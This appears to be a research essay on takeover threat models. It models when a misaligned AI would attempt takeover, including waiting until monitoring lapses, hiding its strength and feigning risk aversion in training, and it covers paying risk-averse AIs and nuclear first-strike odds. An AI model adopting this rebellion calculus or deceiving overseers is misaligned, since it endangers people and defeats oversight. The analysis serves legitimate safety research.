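For caution to win in the long run, losses must also reduce what a gambler can bet later. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, because losing it doesn't reduce next week's stake. An AI system that could retry after each failed attempt without losing anything would be in a similar position, so reckless gambles would not weaken it over time.

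The remaining condition is that nobody can win in a way that stops everyone else from playing. In Kelly's game, one gambler's winnings don't reduce another's, and in the market, the careful trader recovers from bad years because there is always another year. If each year instead carried a 2% chance that some rival would end the contest for good, the market would have only a 55% chance of lasting the thirty years the careful trader needs.

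Kelly's theory and Dubins and Savage's lead to opposite advice about the same roulette wheel because they assume different goals. Kelly's gambler has no target and wants the fastest growth, while Dubins and Savage's wants only to reach a particular sum. Winning a competition decisively is like reaching that sum, because the winner no longer needs to worry about how fast it grows relative to its rivals.

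### One gambler and ten gamblers

The chance that a gamble fails usually gives the cautious side hope, but much less when there are many gamblers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a gambler has a 2% chance of winning outright, a 17% chance of failing and losing everything, and a 1% chance of destroying everyone. In the other 80% of cases nothing is settled and it tries again the next year. The three final outcomes are therefore in the ratio 2 to 17 to 1, so the gambler eventually wins 10% of the time, ruins itself 85% of the time and destroys everyone 5% of the time.

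A cautious side that faces one such gambler survives 85% of the time. If it faces ten whose fortunes are independent, it survives only if all ten fail, and the chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Its chance is 52% against four gamblers, 44% against five, and 4% against twenty. To have an even chance against ten, it would need each one to fail about 93% of the time. The calculation also holds each gambler's odds fixed, whereas defenders who learned from failed attempts would reduce them.

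With ten gamblers, there is roughly a 54% chance that one of them takes everything and a 27% chance that one destroys everyone. Each gambler has only about a 5% chance of winning, half what it would have alone. Nearly every reckless actor can therefore ruin itself while one still wins the contest. Evidence that reckless actors usually ruin themselves does not show that the cautious side is safe unless it also shows how many reckless actors there will be.

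### When the gamblers share one unknown

The 20% figure depends heavily on the gambles being independent. All ten gamblers may face the same obstacle, for example if no available attack can disable every rival. If so, they will all fail, and the main uncertainty is whether takeover is possible at all. In every row of the table below, the cautious side has an 85% chance against one gambler, but the uncertainty gradually shifts from whether each gambler succeeds to whether takeover is possible. "Success" here includes destroying everyone.

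| Chance that success is possible at all | Each gambler's chance of success if it is possible | Cautious side survives one gambler | Cautious side survives ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 85% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 85% | 51% |
| 30% | 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 15% | 100% | 85% | 85% |

In the last row, nine extra gamblers do not increase the danger. The first row probably overstates the danger for AI systems, because copies of one model have the same abilities and blind spots. Ten copies are therefore closer to one gambler than to ten. Systems from different developers differ more, but whether a plague could kill nearly everyone while machines keep running does not depend on which system releases it.

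The last row probably understates the danger, because accidents may not all depend on the same unknown. If all the gamblers share a single 10% chance that takeover is possible, but each has a separate 5% chance of destroying everyone, the cautious side survives ten gamblers about 51% of the time. It is hard to say which row is nearest the truth, and an estimate of the danger that counts gamblers but ignores what they have in common could be wrong by a factor of several.

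Shared uncertainty also makes past failures more informative. With the numbers in the third row, three failed gambles would lower the chance that success is possible from 30% to about 5%. If the gamblers were independent, as in the first row, three failures would not change the odds of a fourth gamble succeeding. This evidence goes out of date, however, because what was impossible for one generation of AI systems may be possible for the next.

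### When winner-take-all contests favour risk-takers

The calculation for ten gamblers takes their number as given, but contests that reward only the winner can also affect how many gamblers there are. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that such contests tend to fill a population with gamblers only under certain conditions. Economists had long conjectured that these contests have this effect, citing patent races, in which the first firm to finish gets everything.

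In the main model, every player inherits its parent's preference for a particular lottery. In each generation, a very large population splits at random into groups of m players, and each player draws a result from its preferred lottery. The player with the highest result in each group has m offspring, and the others have none. A preference spreads if the players who have it are more likely to win than their share of each group.

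In groups of two, a cautious type can drive out a risky one. One of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples compares a certain result of 1 with a gamble that gives 0.25 two-thirds of the time and 2.5 one-third of the time. Both average 1. When the two types meet, the cautious player wins two-thirds of the time, so caution spreads. In this example, the gamble has the advantage in any group of five or more. In a group of ten with nine gamblers, the cautious player wins only if all nine are unlucky, which happens about 2.6% of the time, far below the 10% that an equal chance of winning would give.

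Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that, when groups are large enough, the lottery with the better top end eventually takes over. Above some level, this lottery is at least as likely as its rivals to exceed any given result, and more likely to exceed some. How it performs below that level does not matter. Even a lottery that nearly always ends in ruin can spread through the population if its best result is slightly better than any rival's.

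The result is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest and one winner's offspring, apart from rare mutants, make up the next generation. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a lottery that gives 1 or 2 at even odds with one that gives 0 or 2 at even odds. The first is clearly better, but in a large population somebody almost always draws a 2, so the two types win about equally often and the population alternates between them. A risky type can dominate here only if it has some chance of a result that its rivals cannot reach, the population is large, and mutation is rare. An actor prepared to attempt a takeover arguably meets the first condition when its rivals refuse to attempt one, since refusing rules out the largest prize.

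Two features of the model limit what it implies for a cautious coalition. Its cautious players lose whenever another player does better, whereas a real coalition can keep its position as long as no gambler succeeds completely. The model also draws each player's result independently. If all the gamblers in a group of ten shared a single draw, they would win one-third of the time whether there were one or nine of them. Gambling would then spread when gamblers made up less than a third of the group and decline when they made up more, so it would persist in the population without taking over.

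## When an AI system would gamble rather than wait

An AI system that could attempt a takeover has three outcomes to compare: winning, failing, and whatever it gets if it never tries. Let W, F and S (for safe) be the values that the system itself places on them. If it thinks an attempt would succeed with probability p, the attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F. This is more than S when

p > (S − F)/(W − F).

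The right-hand side is the system's threshold, the chance of success above which it prefers to gamble.

Suppose an AI can either take a guaranteed 1% of the prize or gamble for all of it, and failure leaves it with nothing. If its utility is linear, it values a share in proportion to its size, so W = 1, S = 0.01 and F = 0, and it gambles when its chance of winning is above 1%. If it has square-root utility, the guaranteed 1% is worth √0.01 = 0.1, so it gambles only when its chance of winning is above 10%.

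| Value of a share x to the system | Threshold when the safe offer is 1% | Threshold when the safe offer is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01% | 1% |
| x | 1% | 10% |
| √x | 10% | 32% |
| x^¼ | 32% | 56% |

The outcome of a failed rebellion matters as much as the safe offer. If humans would delete or retrain the system whether or not it rebelled, S equals F and any chance of success is enough for it to rebel. If a failed rebel keeps half of the safe offer, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5% with linear utility, and from 10% to about 3% with square-root utility. With linear utility, a penalty as bad for the system as losing a tenth of the prize raises the threshold from 1% to 10%. A failure that kills everyone counts as an ordinary failure here, because a system that doesn't care about humans gives their deaths no extra weight.

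### Acting early or waiting

The rule compares an attempt now with never trying, but a system may also be able to try later. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding today, expects a 20% chance next year, and gains nothing in between. If there is a 30% chance that its developers replace it or improve their monitoring first, waiting gives it a 14% chance of success, so it waits. If that risk is 60%, waiting gives it only 8%, so it acts now. Replacement counts as a loss only if the system expects its successor to have different goals. Otherwise, it could leave the attempt to the successor.

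James Fearon, a political scientist, explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two sides might fight over such a shift even though both know it is coming. In his model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every round, and a war gives the winner the whole prize for ever. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later one with probability p₂. The declining state pays a one-off cost c for fighting. It can fight now, or accept a deal now and a worse one later, when its bargaining position has weakened. The most that the rising state can give it today is the whole of today's prize. Even that is not enough if

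δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9 and a war that costs the declining state a full round's prize, an increase in the rising state's chances of winning from 30% to just over 34% is enough to cause war. If its chances rise to 60%, fighting now is worth 6 to the declining state, while the best available deal is worth 3.7. The rising state can't commit to keep sharing generously once it is stronger, which is the commitment problem that Powell saw as a cause of many wars.

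An AI system that expects monitoring to improve is in the position of the declining state. Its developers might promise not to use the better tools against it, but they would have difficulty making that promise believable. If the system instead expects to grow stronger, humans have a reason to act early, much as states sometimes attack a rival before it can catch up. The states in Fearon's model know each other's strength, but a rising AI system has a strong reason to look harmless, so humans may not realise that their position is declining.

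### Paying systems that dislike risk

One way to raise the threshold is to change what the system values. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources and then paying them. Such a system values each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. The proposal is a backup in case training fails to give a system the right goals.

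Suppose a misaligned system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the expected amount of resources, its developers have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it from trying. They could hardly deliver that much, and the system might not believe them anyway.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion,

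u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures its dislike of risk. However large w becomes, u never exceeds 1, so a whole universe is worth scarcely more than a few hundred dollars when α = 0.01. If the system thinks its developers will honour an offer of x dollars with probability q, and that a broken promise or a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, it cooperates when q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p. With p = 50% and q = 51%, an offer of $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. With α 10,000 times smaller, the system treats $1,000 gambles almost neutrally and needs about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a very capable system.

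Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. A system with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, whereas a system with α = 0.01 would cooperate. The main attraction of this utility function is that the system's existing wealth doesn't affect these choices, so a system that had saved its wages would be no more inclined to rebel.

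Because u can't exceed 1, no payment can push the threshold above q. A system that puts its chance of victory at 95% and its chance of being paid at 90% will therefore rebel, whatever the offer. Forethought accepts this and expects the deals to work with earlier systems that are less sure of winning, which could then help to align the stronger ones. Trust therefore matters more than the size of the payment. This is Fearon's problem again, because the system has to believe what the developers say they will do later. It may also doubt the evidence that they pay, since they control nearly everything it sees. The proposed remedies include paying reliably from the start, keeping one communication channel free of fake offers, and setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests.

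### Objections to the payment scheme

Critics argue that risk aversion may only delay a takeover until it is likely to work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Risk averse AIs* suggested that humanity might prefer risk-seeking systems, because their early attempts would probably fail and alert everyone. A cautious system might do nothing, or accept deals, until it could win. Thornley replied that a risk-neutral system would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 1%, and that an attempt would probably have to get quite far before the evidence convinced anyone.

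He also argued that paid systems could supply evidence without the danger. Anyone with access to a system could give it money, promise that it would face no consequences, tell it to donate the money to a named charity, and see whether it obeyed. The commenter still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a confession bought in a laboratory. That seems right, but relying on failed takeovers for evidence is dangerous, because ten independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each would have a 40% chance of at least one success.

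Outsiders could also try to bribe a system that is so cheap to satisfy. Its utility function helps prevent this, but only while the system trusts its developers more than the outsiders. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay anything, the outsider can't win by offering more, even the whole universe.

Takeover could also be the cautious choice. A system that worries about catastrophes, or about humans interfering with what it has, might want control as insurance. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a payment lets the system soften a catastrophe, which their risk-averse system values almost as much as preventing one. In their example, it prefers a 10.2% chance of softening a catastrophe to a 10% chance of preventing it. This answer again requires payment to be more likely than victory, so it doesn't help with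 a system nearly certain to win.

It is harder to pay for work that humans can't yet judge, such as alignment research, because a misaligned system could hand over plausible but useless work and still be paid. Deferring payment would help, since the system would be paid only if humans survived and later approved of the work. At the same discount rate, a $394 payment delayed for five years would have to rise to about $633. But the delay also gives the system more reason to doubt that humans will be around to pay it.

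The most serious objection is that training can only use small gambles, because nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to take over the world. A system that already wants to rebel could pretend to be risk-averse until it gets such an opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill think that risk aversion is simple enough for a system to learn before it can pretend in this way. So far there is little evidence for or against this conjecture.

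### Measured attitudes to risk

Experiments give some idea of current language models' starting attitudes toward risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50/50 gamble. They varied the sure payment to find each model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switched between the two options. In one test the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, the sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced every choice 50 times.

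The payments rose in whole tokens, so a model that maximised its expected winnings and took the sure payment in a tie would have a switching point of about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models seem to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception among recent models. It was more cautious, and its answers varied more with the wording.

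In another test, the gamble paid half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Some models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the gamble. That discount rose from about 5% to about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake.

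These discounts can be converted into thresholds for a takeover. An actor with utility x^0.4 would accept an 8% discount on this gamble, and with a safe offer of 1%, it would gamble only if its chance of success were above about 16%. The same model's behaviour at the $10 stakes implies a threshold of 1%. A 15% discount implies more caution than logarithmic utility. Losing everything is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility, so the actor would refuse any gamble that could leave it with nothing. The range from 1% to total refusal mostly shows how little a small set of money questions can settle. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds and hypothetical payments, and warn that such answers may not predict how a model acts when it controls something.

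Models' choices can also depend on whose money is at risk. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI system. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.50 in all three cases. A system that is cautious as a financial adviser could therefore take more risk for itself, and its attitude to its own prospects is what matters for takeover.

Some of the caution comes from the training that makes models helpful and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that this training systematically increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. If training tends to produce caution and good conduct together, systems whose training failed may also be less cautious, though the study did not involve secretly misaligned systems.

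Thornley's proposal depends on caution carrying over from small stakes to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, trained the model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested it on imaginary prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the model's internal activations were adjusted as it ran.

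The rise from 2% to 70% shows that the lesson largely carried over, but it is still far from a safeguard. If the failures in the remaining 30% of cases were random, a system that met ten such opportunities would take at least one of them 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), again with Thornley, tried describing risk aversion to a model instead of training it on the right answers. They wrote short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave them to a copy of the model, which then taught the original. The training used 960 open-ended situations and none in the format of the main test, which lists options with stated probabilities. One test item offers a system with $70,000 in the bank an 86% chance of gaining $28,000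 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The system loses all its savings if its chosen gamble fails. The second option is worth about $679,000 on average and the first about $14,000, but the intended system takes the first because it is less likely to end in ruin.

The results depended on the model. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the answers. On two Gemma models the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test for excessive caution. All four models also came to prefer earlier rewards over later ones. It is hard to say whether that is good, because a system that cares little about the distant future gains less from controlling it but also has less reason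 to wait for wages.

### Many small trades

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to change the safe option. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they describe humans and a misaligned AI as two players who can each attack or leave the other alone. The AI is strong enough to threaten humanity but not certain to win. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets 1,000.

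A single treaty would not solve this, because each side would still gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so the two sides could make many small exchanges, none of which would be disastrous if one side cheated. Each exchange would give each side some evidence about the other and a reason to want the next one.

How well small trades deter an attack depends on what the attacker keeps. Suppose trade brings each side 3,000 in every round, and an attack brings 5,000 once and ends the trade. Trading forever is worth 3,000/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so a system with a δ above 0.4 prefers to trade. If the victor also collects 5,000 in every later round, attacking is better however patient the system is. Small trades therefore protect humans only while they provide something that a victorious AI could not soon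 produce for itself.

If an attack destroyed so much of the economy that the victor got only 2,500, leaving each other alone would become an equilibrium even in a single round, though mutual attack would remain one too. The AI would then prefer peace only if it thought humans were more than two-thirds likely to refrain as well, so both sides would need good reason to trust each other before the first trade.

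Trade also makes the AI richer. This raises S, which makes the gamble less attractive, but it probably raises p as well, since money buys computing power, machines and allies. A linear system that has earned a fifth of the world's resources has a threshold of 20%, but by then its chance of winning might be much higher. The two proposals could work together because a system with the utility function that Forethought recommends wouldn't become bolder as it grew rich.

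### Carlsmith and Barnett on whether the gamble arises

People who worry about AI takeover often say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because it can't learn from a mistake that nobody survives. In a 2024 essay on the phrase, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects it to the first moment when AI systems could take over if they tried. He separates cases by how many systems a takeover would require. In the simplest case, one system could do it alone. In others, several systems would have to coordinate, or would only have to seek power at around the same time, without any agreement.

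Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent any single system from reaching that position, by keeping power spread widely and defences strong. Preventing a joint takeover looks harder to him. If only other powerful AI systems can hold one system in check, all of them together may be strong enough to take over. Humans might still prevent them from coordinating, for example by cutting off their private channels, but that would not stop systems that made similar choices independently. More time between those choices would help, because humans could deal with one system before the next acted.

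He also notes that the ability to take over comes in degrees, so there may be a succession of systems with better and better odds. Under the decision rule, the first system to try may therefore be one that is unlikely to win. A linear system with a safe offer of 1% would try at a 2% chance and would usually fail, which would give humans a warning. A system with a threshold of 90% would pass up all the early chances, and its first attempt would probably succeed and end the contest. Risk aversion thus makes a contest with AI systems more likely to be decided by a single gamble, unless humans use the time before it well.

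Matthew Barnett, in an outline he posted for criticism, argued that a violent takeover is unlikely while humans are still in charge, and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at perhaps 10% over the next 50 years. His first reason is competition. Wealth, national power and company revenue are spread unevenly, but one actor rarely holds more than 80% of any of them, and he expects the same of AI systems. Systems from different projects will have different goals, and even copies of one model may not care about each other's success. Their ability to coordinate should also improve gradually, so people would notice the danger before it became extreme.

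Barnett's other reason is that a system able to take over might still do better by trading and obeying the law. War destroys resources and may fail, and if humans are weak, there is little to gain from defeating them. In terms of the rule, he expects S to be large. If war would destroy a fifth of the eventual prize, a linear system that could expect half of the prize by obeying the law would need more than a 62.5% chance of winning to prefer war. If it could expect only 1%, it would need just over a 1.25% chance. His argument therefore depends on how large a share the law would let AI systems acquire, and on how confident they are that they could keep it.

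Readers objected on both counts. One pointed out that a system planning to use the resources of the solar system might regard 50 years of rebuilding as a minor loss. That depends on how patient the system is. At a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a 50-year delay reduces the value of the prize by about 40%, and at 0.999 by about 5%. Another objection, close to Fearon's argument, was that humans with the help of powerful AI might soon solve alignment, so misaligned systems with an advantage would expect to lose it and would have to act quickly. Barnett replied that this assumes a united group of misaligned systems, which he doubts will exist. He agreed that transferring a great deal of power peacefully within a few years would be a real problem.

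Carlsmith and Barnett agree that rivals can restrain a single system, and they differ mainly on how likely the rivals are to join it. Suppose a takeover needs five systems and would succeed half the time if all five joined. If each system thinks each of the others has an independent 80% chance of joining, it expects all four to join 41% of the time, so the attempt has about a 20% chance of success. If the five are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 50%. If systems attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is at least 30%, the copies would try and the independent systems would not.

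## Whether a first strike could disarm every rival

Between nuclear powers, a state or AI system's chance of winning with a decisive attack depends mostly on its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a splendid first strike. The attacker has to find every weapon the rival could retaliate with and strike them all at nearly the same moment. It has to hide its preparations until then, because a rival that sees them can disperse its weapons or launch them. It also has to survive retaliation from any weapons it misses.

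A first strike can be likely to destroy any given weapon and still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a rival has 20 retaliatory units, such as submarines or groups of missile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all 20 is only 36% (0.95²⁰). To have a 99% chance of destroying all 20, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. Against 200 units at 95% each, its chance of destroying them all is about one in 28,000.

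An attacker that can tolerate some retaliation has better odds. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 units, it misses at most one 74% of the time and at most two 92% of the time. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He also described a long dispute over whether partial success matters. He said most academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal means little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy, by his account, has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that limiting the damage is worth the effort.

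The comparison that decides whether an AI system gambles applies to a nuclear strike too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) solves it for V, the least that winning must be worth for a strike to pay, where I is the cost of the attempt, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance of disarming the rival:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 36% chance of success is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than 181. That threshold falls to 6.3 at a 95% chance of success, and to just over 1 at 99.95%. Retaliation therefore deters even an attacker with much to gain, unless the attacker is nearly sure of success.

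As with the ten gamblers, the result depends on whether the strikes succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on one unknown, such as whether a new way of tracking submarines works at all, the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all 20 units. So a defender has a good reason to keep weapons of different kinds, as the United States does with silos, submarines and bombers. If each kind depended on a separate unknown, with the same 95% odds, the attacker's chance of destroying all three would be 86%.

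### Why retaliation needs protecting

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argued that two nuclear-armed sides would not deter each other simply by having the weapons, as many people in the 1950s assumed they would. A retaliating force has to survive the attack, receive the order to respond, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. If each weapon has an 80% chance at each of these five steps, about 33 out of 100 succeed. If an attacker cuts each chance to 50%, only about three do. An attacker can therefore greatly weaken deterrence even if it cannot destroy the arsenal outright. Wohlstetter later wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a second-strike capability was neither automatic nor easy.

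Vulnerable weapons are also dangerous when neither side wants a war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could be drawn into attacking because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. Suppose that each side has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that each percentage point in the other's chance of attacking adds 0.8 of a point to its own. Accounting for the other's 5% raises each side's chance to 9%, accounting for that 9% raises it to 12.2%, and the chance eventually settles at 25%. If both sides protect their weapons well, striking first gains them less, so each point might add only 0.2 and the chance would settle at about 6%.

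In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis studied how measures that make one state safer often make others less safe. He thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. No state can reliably stop nuclear weapons, but Jervis reasoned that secure retaliation has the same effect as an advantage for the defence, since an attack gains nothing. A shield against missiles, which sounds defensive, can therefore make a first strike more attractive by stopping the retaliation.

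In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a "safe first strike" among the ways a new technology could threaten civilisation. He imagines a Cold War in which neither side could protect its weapons from surprise attack, so mutual fear might easily have led to all-out war. He considers it partly luck that submarines were hard to find.

### What happens as both sides invest more

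Whether an attacker has the advantage can also depend on how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, rising investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simplified version of the cyber case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found, which number 100x(1 − x) on average. That is 9 flaws when x is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90% and 1 at 99%. These figures assume that both sides improve together. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker has 45 to choose from. In this model, a defender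 whose rival has much better AI therefore remains vulnerable.

In that model the attacker needs only one flaw, and the defender has to fix them all. In a disarming strike, the attacker has to destroy everything and the defender needs only a few survivors, so large arsenals help the defender. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, considers a state that needs a certain number of its missiles to survive a first strike. Suppose it needs 100, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker then needs 200 missiles to reduce an arsenal of 200 to 100 survivors, 800 to do the same to an arsenal of 400, and 2,400 for an arsenal of 800. Two sides with 800 missiles each are therefore safer than two sides with 200 each, and an agreement to cut both arsenals equally could make a first strike easier.

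*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* adds that states may be worst off when the attacker's advantage is moderate. In its model, a strong defence keeps the peace with little spending on arms, and a strong offence makes wars likely but short. Between these extremes, states spend heavily on arms and still fight large wars. AI that only partly weakened deterrence could have a similar effect. Even a short war does serious harm, though, and the loser may have to live under the winner for a very long time.

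### The American monopoly, 1945–49

From 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power and could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. The period is therefore a natural test of whether a state with such an advantage uses it to win for good.

Declassified figures show that the US nuclear stockpile was small during the monopoly, with about 2 weapons at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Some prominent people still wanted to use the advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the US military, favoured a preventive attack, meaning one made now because the rival is expected to be stronger later. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, General Orvil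 Anderson lost his command of the Air War College for talking publicly about bombing Soviet nuclear sites.

The government did not attack partly because it doubted an attack would work. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not, by itself, make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The policy paper NSC-68, written for President Truman in 1950, rejected preventive war partly for this reason and partly because many Americans would have found it repugnant. Winter-Levy also emphasises that US leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

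This makes the monopoly weak evidence that states will pass up a decisive win, because it did not clearly offer one. It is better evidence that an attacker can be safe from nuclear retaliation and still be unable to end the contest. Later periods may be fairer tests of restraint. The policy researcher Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, writes that the United States briefly had nuclear primacy, the ability to strike without suffering serious retaliation, in the 1950s. He also cites a secret 1983 government study that found a new missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack either time. But Pimpale thinks that more accurate weapons with smaller warheads could cut civilian deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection.

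A misaligned AI system might not have any of these scruples, and a threat to destroy cities would not deter it if it had no stake in them. But it would have to disable everyone who could shut down the machines it runs on, not just the nuclear powers. If 100 separate groups could do so, and it had an independent 99% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping them all would be only 37%. A single method that worked on everyone, like the plague in the earlier example, would avoid this problem.

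### Whether AI could expose hidden weapons

Most of the recent argument concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could locate mobile missile launchers, create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and their command centres especially quickly.

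In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI. In a longer article, he estimates that such a country would take two to five years to build what it needed for the strike.

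Submarines are the hardest target. Pimpale proposes using large groups of satellites to search for them with radar and lasers. Radar can detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and he says lasers could find stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather. The sightings would be brief, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines, and drones currently have trouble operating on their own.

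Winter-Levy is much more doubtful. Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, so navies rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most drones have limited endurance, and rivals could sabotage sensors placed in contested waters. Defenders can use decoys, and Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. He acknowledges that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never well enough for a splendid first strike.

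Submarine specialists tend to support him. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of sonar recordings offered a real improvement in detection, and that this improvement was gradual and posed no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are now hard to find. That does not rule out trouble in the mid-2030s. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the same technologies can also protect submarines. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, which conflicts more directly with Pimpale's forecast.

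Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is well suited to finding patterns in them. Even an approximate location for a launcher would help, because fewer warheads would be needed to cover the area. Even before modern AI, Li (2007) concluded in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* that China's mobile missiles were not guaranteed to survive an attack by the large US arsenal. However, he doubted that a proposed US radar system could track them continuously if China took countermeasures.

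The countermeasures are often cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, mentions decoy launchers and netting over roads. Pimpale expects AI to find most launchers anyway, but agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. He adds that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker would need to track them only if it had lost the element of surprise. Sending the launchers out on patrol in a crisis protects them, but the rival may see it as preparation for an attack, which is the situation Schelling worried about.

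### Whether missile defence could deal with the rest

Missile defence would let an attacker succeed with an imperfect strike. Suppose that each of the 20 units in the earlier example would fire ten missiles if it survived, and that defences had a 95% chance of stopping each missile. The attacker's chance of suffering no hits would rise from 36% to 67%. If the defences stopped 99% of missiles, the attacker's chance would be 91%.

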